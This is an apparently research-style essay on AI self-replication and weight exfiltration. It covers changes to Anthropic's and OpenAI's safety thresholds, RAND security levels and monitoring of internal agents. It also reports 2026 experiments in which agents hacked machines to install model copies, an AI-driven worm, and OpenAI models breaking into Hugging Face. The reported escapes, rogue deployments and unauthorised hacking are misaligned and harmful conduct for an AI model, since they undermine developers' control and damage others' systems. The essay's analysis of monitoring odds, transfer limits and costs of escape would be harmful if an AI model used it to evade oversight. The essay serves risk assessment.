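Anthropic thought a level 3 model would be unlikely to survive in the real world, or to get past even simple measures against stealing its own weights. The safeguards were mainly meant to stop people from stealing the model and misusing it. Anthropic also saw a small risk that a stolen model would later be improved enough to survive and spread. Replication "in the real world" appeared only in a tentative sketch of level 4, which described a model that could clearly replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely,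 but that a focused human effort could still stop.

The tests were also meant to give early warning. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to test its models each time effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, rose fourfold. It aimed to set the pass mark low enough that a model which just reached it would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the level that worried the company. If a model passed and Anthropic then decided the test had been too cautious, the company could write a new test and amend the policy before training continued.

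### From trigger to checkpoint

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the replication threshold with a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer be required to apply them. Anthropic said it had originally wanted "some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats", but now believed that replication abilities at the level it had first considered did not call for level 3 protection.

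The checkpoint tests software engineering rather than replication itself. A model reaches it by completing a wide range of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic regarded the ability to do such tasks as a possible precursor to both replication and automated AI research. This is partly reasonable, because an agent that can't handle several hours of programming is unlikely to keep a network of copies running. But an agent that programs well may still fail a bank's identity check, and a software test can't show whether it could pay for its own servers.

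The change was smaller in practice than on paper, because Anthropic still aimed to have level 3 security fully or nearly in place by the time a model reached the checkpoint, although an aim is less binding than a commitment. The definition of security also became narrower. In 2023 Anthropic had counted a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use" among the risks its containment measures should address, but the 2024 security standards were for protection against "malicious actors". Anthropic addressed the danger of models with their own goals mostly through a new threshold for automated AI research, at which it expected to need a strong argument that the model wasn't pursuing misaligned goals.

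In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that in its latest tests it had replaced the policy's original placeholder tasks with ones it thought were a better test. It did this before changing the policy, although one reading of the old policy required an amendment first. The admission is still on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026).

A comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* examines the replacement. The test had five tasks, and a model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. The warning line was 50%, so a model had to pass three tasks to reach it. The commenter concluded that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy, but thought it might have used a bad test for its warning line. The scoring was cautious, since a model with an independent 7% chance of success on each attempt would have had a roughly even chance of setting off the warning. The choice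 of tasks is easier to criticise, because success on a few engineering problems is only indirect evidence about replication.

### OpenAI's research category

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split the earlier Model Autonomy category into three. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI tests models for tracked abilities before major releases and must have safeguards ready when a model crosses a threshold. Autonomous replication and adaptation became a research category, as did long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. For research categories, OpenAI promises to work on threat models and tests, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible.

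OpenAI's reason was that the threat models for replication and long-range autonomy were "not yet sufficiently mature". To be tracked, a danger has to meet five criteria:

- there is a plausible way for frontier AI to cause the harm
- tests can measure the abilities involved
- the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021
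- the harm would be immediate, or there would be no feasible way to put it right

OpenAI did not say which of these criteria replication failed. It was likely measurement, since even RepliBench, released the same month, tested only the separate skills involved. METR's view that hidden clusters would make a complete shutdown impractical would support tracking replication under the last criterion.

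The research category is narrower than its name suggests. It covers an AI that can survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm, "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". An AI that hacked into servers to install its copies, like the one the safety team worries about in *AI 2027*, would therefore come mainly under cybersecurity. The research category better fits agents like METR's, which pay for their computers through email fraud. But at $200 million a year, the illustrative income used earlier, such agents would take 500 years to steal $100 billion, so they would have to do other kinds of damage to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

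OpenAI plans to make replication a tracked category if the research justifies it. The first model it released under the new version was o3.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote its policy, giving three main reasons (Anthropic, 2026). Models had come close to thresholds, but tests had not clearly shown whether they had crossed them. Governments had become less interested in regulating AI. The safeguards for the highest levels might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. These are reasons to loosen thresholds in general and are not specific to replication.

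Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with the access and ability to carry out serious sabotage, and one concerns automated research. The policy has no threshold for replication and no longer includes the checkpoint. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* states that version 3.0 removed replication from the level 3 thresholds, but replication had already stopped being an automatic trigger in version 2.0.

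The remaining thresholds are also less binding than those of 2023. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. So putting replication back on the list of thresholds would not by itself restore the old promise to pause.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists self-exfiltration as one of eight ways Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best model, might commit or enable sabotage. Anthropic thought even a successful escape was less likely to lead to catastrophic or irreversible harm than most of the other seven. It expected an escaped Claude to have trouble paying for its computers, and thought technical errors might shut it down even if nobody was looking for it. The company also thought that catching Claude trying to escape might reduce risk by more than a successful escape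 would increase it, presumably because people would then take the danger more seriously.

Anthropic was somewhat more worried about a lasting rogue deployment on its own machines. It rated monitoring as only a weak protection against this, and wrote that "even one successful launch could have serious consequences". *AI 2027* ranks the two dangers the same way.

The judgement about escape depends heavily on the limits of one model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic expected it to fail visibly much more often than it succeeded, and to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning. The company listed developments that would cast doubt on the report, including a gain in reasoning ability equal to about three months of progress at the early 2025 rate. Because of such developments, it planned a new report every three to six months, and the February conclusion shouldn't be applied to December's models.

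### The argument over the thresholds

The case for dropping the thresholds is that copying does not do much harm by itself, while other abilities matter more and may arrive sooner. Anthropic added its AI research threshold in the same revision that demoted replication, reasoning that faster AI development could outpace its ability to assess new dangers. OpenAI kept self-improvement as a tracked category for a similar reason. METR had also given replication low priority.

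Events have partly supported this ranking. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. The newer threshold for automated research is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. METR's estimate in November implied that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress about 1.7-fold, which would put the company close to that threshold.

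Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI, objects to OpenAI's change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thinks autonomous replication is worrying enough to track even if nobody can yet link it to a particular disaster, and that a policy to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" is doomed. This is a weakness in OpenAI's approach, because the main worry about a large population of agents is that nobody can predict what it would do. OpenAI could reply that a company can't set a sensible safeguard against a danger it can't describe. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the research categories but criticises other parts of version 2.

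The timing has also made the changes look bad. The thresholds became weaker while test scores were rising:

| Date | Change in policy | Public evidence at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic makes replication a trigger | METR's first agents fail most tasks easier than replication |
| October 2024 | Anthropic makes it a checkpoint | Two months later, the Fudan team reports working copies |
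| April 2025 | OpenAI makes it a research category | The best model has a pass@10 above 50% in 15 of 20 RepliBench families |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's rewrite has no checkpoint | AISI has reported a rise from 5% to 60% on 11 of those families |

Palisade Research reported further gains in self-replication in May 2026, in tests that included breaking into computers. The dates don't establish why Anthropic changed its policy. Its first change came before the Fudan results, and its explanation is consistent with its 2023 policy, which never counted replication in the lab as evidence that a model could escape.

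Neither company replaced the low threshold with a higher one, which is harder to explain. If a 50% score on laboratory tasks was too easy to reach, Anthropic could have developed its 2023 sketch of level 4 into a threshold for replication in the real world. It could have set that threshold far above anything a model had achieved and still told the public in advance what result would make it act. Instead, a company that sees replication scores rise has to decide case by case whether the rise matters, when it may be in a hurry to release the model.

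### Laws and published frameworks

Anthropic credits its first safety policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. Governments have since begun to put some of these voluntary practices into law. Anthropic writes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act have started to require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Publication at least allows outsiders to notice when a company removes a threshold from its policy.

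A company's own policy may therefore no longer cover everything the company does about self-replication. Anthropic handles legal requirements in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also sets out how the company handles critical safety incidents, including reports to outside bodies. Loss of control is broader than self-replication, so the tiers for it need not include a self-replication test.

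### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, outside experts argued that the models might have reached the point at which OpenAI's own rules required it to pause their development, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires a pause when a model reaches the "Critical" level in a tracked category and OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards. Cybersecurity has a Critical level, but replication doesn't because OpenAI doesn't track it.

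OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by then the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was still keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It had first paused work after assessing the hacking ability of Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

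It was less clear who would apply the new rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had placed a model at that level. It judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Anthropic's three revisions between the February rewrite and the end of May concerned automated research, outside review and biological weapons, and none restored a replication threshold.

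The Astra decision somewhat supports OpenAI's view that its tracked categories can cover the most dangerous forms of replication. An agent able to break into well-defended servers would face the strictest rules whether or not it could copy itself. The cybersecurity category would be much less likely to cover an agent like those in the Fudan experiments, which copied themselves to machines they already had permission to use.

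## 2024 to 2026: how hard it is to take a frontier model's weights

The agents in the Fudan experiments could copy themselves because the researchers had left the model weights in a folder the agents could read. An agent built on a closed frontier model has no such access, because its weights are on separate machines in guarded data centres. While the weights stay there, the developer can switch off every copy.

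Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023) that developers should test whether a model could steal its own weights. *Linkpost for Jan Leike on self-exfiltration* quotes his rule of thumb that you control a model if it runs on your servers. If it runs on someone else's, you have to ask the owner to stop it, and the owner may be slow or unwilling. The loss is also probably permanent, because it is hard to find every backup of a file that is easy to copy.

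According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), contractors at outside companies gained unauthorised access to several Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. If the contractors had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the models by cutting off their access.

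While a model can't get its weights out, this danger doesn't depend on the model's goals. Once it can, the developer has to be confident that the model won't do so on its own and that nobody will tell it to. Leike also pointed out that good security makes escape less likely, but a model that gets past strong defences will be more capable than one that got past weak ones, and so able to do more harm.

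### RAND's five levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) examines what it would take to stop people from stealing a model. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, government and the security industry. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers a developer could probably keep out.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | OpenBrain in *AI 2027* |
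|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Early 2026 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Mid-2026 |
| SL4 | Leading states, in most of their standard operations | "Barely on the horizon" in early 2026 |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | "Barely on the horizon" in early 2026 |

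The top two security levels, SL4 and SL5, differ mainly in how much effort by an attacking state they are meant to withstand. A leading state can carry out more than a hundred operations a year of the kind that SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires SL5.

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. From SL3 upwards, RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. It asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An attacker with a one-in-two chance of getting past each layer would get past two layers in a quarter of its attempts, and past eight in one attempt out of 256. These odds hold only if the layers are independent, which is hard to achieve when the same staff and suppliers build them all.

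RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026.

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought the measures for SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work, and nobody has tested them against a serious attack by a state.

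*AI 2027* uses these levels for OpenBrain and mentions no further upgrade between mid-2026 and the finding about Agent-2 in January 2027. At SL3, OpenBrain should be able to stop a disgruntled employee or a criminal gang, but not a leading state. By February, Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers and thousands of copies can work at once, so SL3 probably wouldn't stop its hacking. This makes it easier to believe that Agent-2 could "somehow" escape, as the scenario puts it. In the story, though, a state takes the weights, and a state has advantages that Agent-2 lacks, such as spies and people it can bribe or threaten.

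### How well companies guard their weights

Companies don't publish their RAND security levels. Thiergart (2025), in a May talk titled *Security*, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, though a few might have started on SL4 and some were much further behind. She based this on her own impressions from dealing with the companies. She also has a reason to stress the gap, because she co-leads a task force that wants American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. If she was right, the leading companies were slightly ahead of OpenBrain, which is still at SL2 in early 2026.

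The most detailed public account comes from Anthropic, in its February 2026 risk report. The company designed its protections to stop most attackers without a state's resources, including criminal groups, political hackers and corporate spies. It left three groups out:

- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic
- about ten other groups with comparable resources
- "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access

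This is roughly SL3 without the most dangerous insiders. The report lists ten notable controls. Some limit who can access the weights and where anyone can store them, some slow large transfers, and others help staff notice unusual activity.

The security of Anthropic's weights also depends on the companies that own the data centres it uses. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights can be no safer than its compute providers make them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage, and the post doubts that it could withstand espionage by the companies that host its models. Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, replied that a policy update had excluded sophisticated insiders from the commitment. The writer took this to mean that Anthropic counts executives at its providers as sophisticated insiders. If so,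 the reply answers the charge that Anthropic broke its promise but does not make the weights any safer.

By August Anthropic was more explicit. According to ai.rud.is, it said in its second risk report that no frontier developer, Anthropic included, could protect its weights against states with the most advanced methods. It expected this to get harder because new data centres come from providers whose security varies, attackers' abilities grow faster than defences, and closing off other ways to exploit a model makes stealing its weights more worthwhile.

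All of this mainly concerns human thieves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, adds the risk of "our own models hacking out of Anthropic systems". Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and in April it began a security drive that took priority over research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. The company has not published a test of whether one of its own models could get its weights out despite these measures.

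### What three terabytes means in practice

RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard than a company's other secrets. A frontier model's weights contain too much information for anyone to pass on by talking, but an engineer can remember the model's design, which is much smaller. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a person can pass on some research insights in a brief conversation.

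The leading model in *AI 2027* takes up about 3 terabytes, or 3 million megabytes. At 100 megabytes a second, sending it would take:

3,000,000 ÷ 100 = 30,000 seconds, or about 8 hours and 20 minutes

That is only one night, but it is a very unusual amount of data for one model to send. A reply of 1,000 words is about 6 kilobytes, so the weights are the size of 500 million such replies. A developer can limit outgoing data to far less than 100 megabytes a second and still send a great deal of text. At 1 megabyte a second, the transfer would take about 35 days, which gives the developer much longer to notice and stop it. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought they would not stop theft and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

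Hardware is the other obstacle. At $2 an hour each, the 38 H100 chips needed to hold the file would cost $76 an hour, or about $670,000 a year. A company or government that stole the weights could easily pay this, and would avoid the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4. An escaped model starts with no money and no legal identity. It would have to earn or steal the rent, or take over machines whose owner would probably notice the loss.

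Smaller models are easier both to send and to run. A 14-gigabyte model takes 140 seconds to send at 100 megabytes a second, or just under four hours at 1 megabyte a second, and can run on a good gaming computer. Better hardware also makes a model of the same size easier to run. If each chip had twice the memory and cost half as much to rent, the yearly bill for the 3-terabyte model would fall to about $170,000.

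RAND expected frontier models to keep growing, which would make theft easier to spot. But the size needed for any particular skill may fall even while the newest model stays very large. Size would then still protect the best model of the day, but it would do less and less to stop an AI that could hack as well as Agent-2 from copying itself out.

### Whether an AI inside the company has the advantage

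An AI that works for its developer already has access that an outside thief would have to work hard to get. Thiergart thinks companies should treat AI models as a new kind of insider threat, able to act in ways and on a scale that security teams have never dealt with. She thinks strong containment can delay a superintelligent AI but can't hold it indefinitely.

Anthropic's own account supports the comparison with insiders. In early 2026 the company used Claude Opus 4.6 for work that included model training and security, while its protections did not cover people with lasting access to systems that process weights. An agent with the same access would presumably be just as hard to stop. Anthropic rated the security of its weights as only a weak factor among those that made self-exfiltration less dangerous.

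It rated monitoring higher, as a moderate factor. A model does much of its reasoning in text that the company can read, whereas an employee can plan a theft in private. For more than 90% of staff, an AI supervisor checked at least a tenth of the code changes and commands that Claude produced. Anthropic thought that starting an escape would take a small number of highly suspicious actions, and that its monitoring would more likely than not detect a failed attempt.

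Even imperfect monitoring can be valuable against a clumsy model. Suppose, for illustration, that a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, that the company catches 60% of the failures, and that it stops the model for good the first time it catches one. The chance that the model escapes before the company stops it is then:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 16%

If the model succeeds in half of its attempts, the chance rises to about 63%, although the monitoring is as good as before.

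Events in the summer of 2026 also gave a reason to doubt the monitoring. Anthropic learned that its models had got into real systems during outside tests only when it reviewed its records, after OpenAI had reported a similar problem. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, asks whether a company that missed this would notice an escape. Anthropic replies that its own security was not at fault, because the tests ran on another organisation's systems, but admits that its monitoring had neglected such tests. It has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. The failure is still relevant because it shows that a company can be wrong about where its models are running unmonitored.

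After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the post *But have the weights left the server* demanded proof that no model had also copied itself elsewhere. Several readers thought it very unlikely that one had. One explained that an agent almost certainly uses three computers: one runs the model, one keeps track of the agent's task, and one carries out its commands. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox has escaped only from the third, while the weights are on the first, which companies guard much more carefully. Another reader saw no sign that any weights had left.

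The readers were probably right, but they were relying on how such systems usually work, and one admitted to guessing about OpenAI's. The writer answered that OpenAI should have to show that nothing had left, however unlikely an escape seemed. That is reasonable to ask of a company that took days to notice the original breakout, particularly if it could not recall a lost copy.

A model might also gain little by leaving. Leike expected an escaped model to become outdated, because it would lack the chips and probably the skill to build better models. It might do no more than pay its computing bills through crime, or somebody might steal it again. A model can instead seek resources inside the company that built it. METR found in 2026 that models at four companies could start minimal rogue deployments inside those companies, though according to Wiblin they were very bad at key parts of the process.

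Anthropic counted the limited harm from an escape as another moderate factor in its favour. Mowshowitz rejects this for newer models. He sees no reason to assume an escape by Model 2, an unreleased Anthropic model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, would be anything other than "quite bad". He is also unconvinced that Anthropic can reliably prevent future escapes.

Leike's point about outdated models concerns an escaped model's influence compared with newer ones, so it doesn't settle this disagreement. A model can fall far behind the frontier and still be as good at fraud or hacking as when it escaped. How much harm it does with those skills depends on whether defenders have used the newer models to improve their protection.

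## May and June 2026: experiments that joined breaking in and copying

The agents in the Fudan experiments copied themselves to machines they already had permission to use, and RepliBench scored each skill separately. On 7 May 2026 Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, in which an agent had to break into a machine and then set up a working model on it. Less than four weeks later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a worm that spread through a small imitation of a company network.

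These experiments therefore tested two parts of the Agent-2 finding together: hacking into servers and installing copies. They provide almost no evidence about evading detection, because nobody was looking for the agents and the agents weren't trying to hide.

### Breaking into one machine

Palisade told each agent which machine to attack and what to leave there, but not what weakness the machine had or how to get in. The target had one planted weakness, an easy version of a kind common in real software. A run counted as a success if the model on the target answered a query, and the new copy did not have to attack anything.

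The open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT agents could not, because their weights are on their developers' servers. Instead, they installed Qwen3.5-122B from files that Palisade had put on the first machine. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) explains this difference, but someone who reads only a headline could easily miss it. The study's best-known result, 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, is the rate at which a Claude agent installed another company's model.

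| Model | Weights copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
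| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The samples are small. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs, so its true success rate could be from about 20% to 50%. Opus 4.6's could be from about 65% to 90%. Opus 4.6 is clearly better at this task than GPT-5.4, but the difference between the two best Qwen models could be due to chance.

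Even so, the Qwen results suggest that a model doesn't have to be very large to do this. Qwen3.6-27B has less than a quarter as many weights as Qwen3.5-122B and did at least as well. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy, while its successor of the same size produced four. Palisade ran the smaller models on a single data-centre chip, which it says costs a dollar or two an hour to rent.

### What the refusals change

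Palisade's headline success rates exclude the runs in which an agent refused. That is reasonable in a test of capability, since a refusal doesn't show whether the agent could have done the task. METR took a similar approach in 2023, when a person overrode the models' refusals. But a user who makes one request may get a refusal, and counting refusals as failures lowers GPT-5.4's success rate from 33% to 15%.

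Counting refusals also changes how the models compare. Palisade points out that Qwen3.5-122B, at 19%, did better than Opus 4, a leading model of a year earlier, at 6%, but when refusals are counted the two are almost level, at 7% and 6%. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, ties with GPT-5.4 at 33% when refusals are left out, but leads by 27% to 15% when they are counted.

Refusals would not do much to stop a determined person. They were erratic and depended partly on how the researchers worded the request. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% against later ones. Anyone with an open-weight model's file can also retrain it not to refuse. The rate that excludes refused runs therefore better indicates what a criminal could get from these models, while the rate over all runs is closer to what a casual user would get.

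### Better at installing, not at breaking in

Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs. Opus 4.5 did so in every run it didn't refuse, and Opus 4.6 in 35 out of 36. Better hacking therefore doesn't explain the rise from 6% to 81%. Opus 4 usually failed after taking control. It copied the weights onto the target in only eight runs and had a working model there in two, whereas Opus 4.6 copied the weights in 35.

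The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the researchers link the rise to progress in both hacking and coding. But the target was so easy to break into that the study couldn't measure progress in hacking. The study therefore provides little evidence about well-protected machines, but good evidence that installing a model is no longer much of an obstacle for the best agents. In AISI's 2025 tests, setting up copies was one of the stages where even the best models still struggled.

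The open-weight models had trouble at both stages. Qwen3.5-122B took control of the target in 30 of the 47 runs it didn't refuse, and produced a working copy in nine. Palisade attributes most of the later failures to agents running out of room for their working text and file transfers taking too long, "rather than capability limits". The distinction is small, because an agent that can't keep track of a long job lacks something it would need in the real world, though a better harness might supply it.

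### From one machine to four

To spread, an agent needs its copies to break into machines and copy themselves too, and Palisade tested whether they could. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and set up a copy there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to one in India. Each target had a different weakness. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each, without human help. Palisade then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

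The chain proves that a copy can carry on the work, but one success does not establish how often this happens. If every step succeeded 33% of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B did against the first target, about one attempt in 27 would get through three steps. For Qwen3.5-122B, Palisade measured the later steps by saving a machine after a successful copy and starting many new runs from it. The success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third, where the weaknesses were also different. At those rates, about one attempt in a thousand would get through all three steps without retrying any of them.

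Palisade also published a simulator that extends its results to an unlimited supply of targets. In it, as The Decoder reports, Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. That is about what one gets if every copy makes an attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time, because the population then grows 1.81-fold in each of 16 rounds:

1.81^16 ≈ 13,000

In the experiment, however, Opus 4.6 installed Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded only 19% of the time. If the original Opus agent kept its 81% success rate and every Qwen copy had a 19% rate, there would be about 65 copies after twelve hours. To reach 13,000, Opus would have to copy itself, and it would first need to obtain its own weights. Palisade calls its figure an upper limit because the agents knew which machines to attack and those machines had weak defences. It expects strong defences to stop most real attempts immediately.

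### A worm on a network of 33 machines

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, tested whether small models that anyone can download are capable enough to drive a computer worm. They used an open-weight model from 2025, which they have not named, that fits on one data-centre chip. They withheld much of the worm's design to avoid helping criminals, but plan to let vetted researchers see it.

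Their test network had 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and smaller connected devices. Each had at least one planted weakness, based on public catalogues of the flaws and mistakes that attackers exploit. The worm began on one machine with no information about the others and had seven days to spread without human help. It had to find its own targets, whereas Palisade's agents had a named target. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times.

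On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took control of 23.1 machines and started copies on 20.4 of them. Those copies made further copies, reaching about five generations on average and seven at most.

Guan and colleagues summarise this as the worm exploiting 73.8% of the network and copying itself to 61.8%. The second figure is the 20.4 machines it copied itself to divided by the 33 in the network. The first matches the 23.1 machines it entered divided by the 31.3 weaknesses it identified, but 23.1 is 70% of the 33 machines. The difference is small, but others have repeated the higher figure. For example, Goldman (2026) writes in *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of* that the worm broke into nearly three-quarters of the machines.

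The definition of a copy matters more. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have a chip that could run the model. A copy on any of the others was a harness that relied on a model running elsewhere. In the main experiment, the researchers ran the model for every copy on their own pool of chips, because they had only 30 and wanted to test several networks at once. They tested the full process separately, on machines with real chips, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). The 62% figure therefore measures how far the harness spread, whereas Palisade counted an attempt as a success only if the new machine had a working model.

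The two experiments also made different parts of the job easy. Palisade's agents had a trivial break-in but then had to install everything themselves. The Toronto worm had to break into many different machines, but it had ready-made software for copying itself, which the researchers added after the agent kept making mistakes at that stage. With this help, it copied itself to 88% of the machines it controlled. Neither team tested an agent that had to break into a variety of machines and also do the whole installation unaided.

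### What repeated tries do to poor odds

The worm's individual attacks often failed. It identified the weakness in 82% of attempts but got control in only 44%. In two-thirds of the failed break-ins, it had a suitable plan but wrote faulty code. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, multiplies success rates of about 80%, 53% and 88% for the three stages to estimate that a full attack works about 37% of the time. His 53% comes from averages that weight every machine equally, so easy machines count for more than they do in the raw count of attempts. Using the 44% figure instead gives an estimate between 32% and 39%, depending on whether that figure already includes attempts that failed at the first stage.

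A worm with those odds can still take over most of a network if it keeps trying. When one copy failed against a machine, another could try later and might take a different approach. As with RepliBench's pass@10, the chance of at least one success rises quickly with the number of tries. At 6%, Opus 4's success rate in Palisade's test, 30 independent tries give about an 84% chance. If each try takes an hour, an agent that nobody interrupts could make all 30 in little more than a day.

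Repeated attempts on the same machine are not fully independent. If every attempt on the Toronto network had had the same 37% chance of success, ten attempts per machine would have broken into almost all of them. But about 13 of the 33 machines had no copy after a week, and the spread slowed as the harder machines remained. An agent that lacks a skill needed to break into a particular machine may fail there every time.

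Failed attempts can also reveal the agent. Suppose each failure has a one-in-five chance of alerting somebody who then stops the agent for good. An agent with a 6% chance of success per try would succeed before being stopped only about 24% of the time, even with no limit on the number of tries. Neither experiment included this risk.

Repeated tries also affect whether a population of copies can grow. At 6% per try, a copy needs about 17 tries on average to produce one successor. If it makes one try an hour and never runs out of targets, the population grows as long as owners take more than about 17 hours on average to remove a copy. At 81%, owners would have to remove each copy in little more than an hour on average to prevent growth. Both teams measured something about the rate of copying in the simple growth model and set the rate of removal to zero.

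### How fast it spread, and against what

The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half the network. Older worms spread far faster because they only had to repeat a fixed attack, while the Toronto worm called its model hundreds of times for each target. Guan and colleagues accept that this gives defenders more time, but expect that time to shrink as hardware and models improve. The worm might have spread even more slowly without the researchers' chips, because it would have had to find enough computing power of its own.

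At first, the number of infected machines rose steadily rather than doubling at regular intervals. A network of 33 machines is too small to show much about exponential growth, because five doublings would fill it.

The worm relied on publicly known flaws, careless settings and weak passwords, and did not discover new kinds of flaw. However, it could use flaws made public after the model's training had ended. The researchers planted flaws from April and May 2026 on three further machines and let the worm read the published information about them. It took control in 41 of 67 attempts. Organisations often take months to install a repair after a flaw is announced. This delay is already dangerous, and a worm of this kind would make it more dangerous.

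The team's results don't support the stronger conclusion that Nicolas Papernot, who led the project, draws in The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), that "You have to have a perfectly secure system to defend against this". The worm failed to enter about three in ten machines, even though every machine had a planted weakness and nobody defended any of them. Every machine in the test could also connect to every other, and according to the team's website, even basic barriers between parts of a network would greatly limit the worm's reach.

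No single repair would stop a worm that tries any flaw it can find. Gary McGraw, who runs an AI security nonprofit, told Goldman that the result was "bigger than Mythos", referring to Claude Mythos, the model Anthropic withheld from the public in April because of its hacking ability. His reason is that smaller models that anyone can download are now good enough to drive such a worm.

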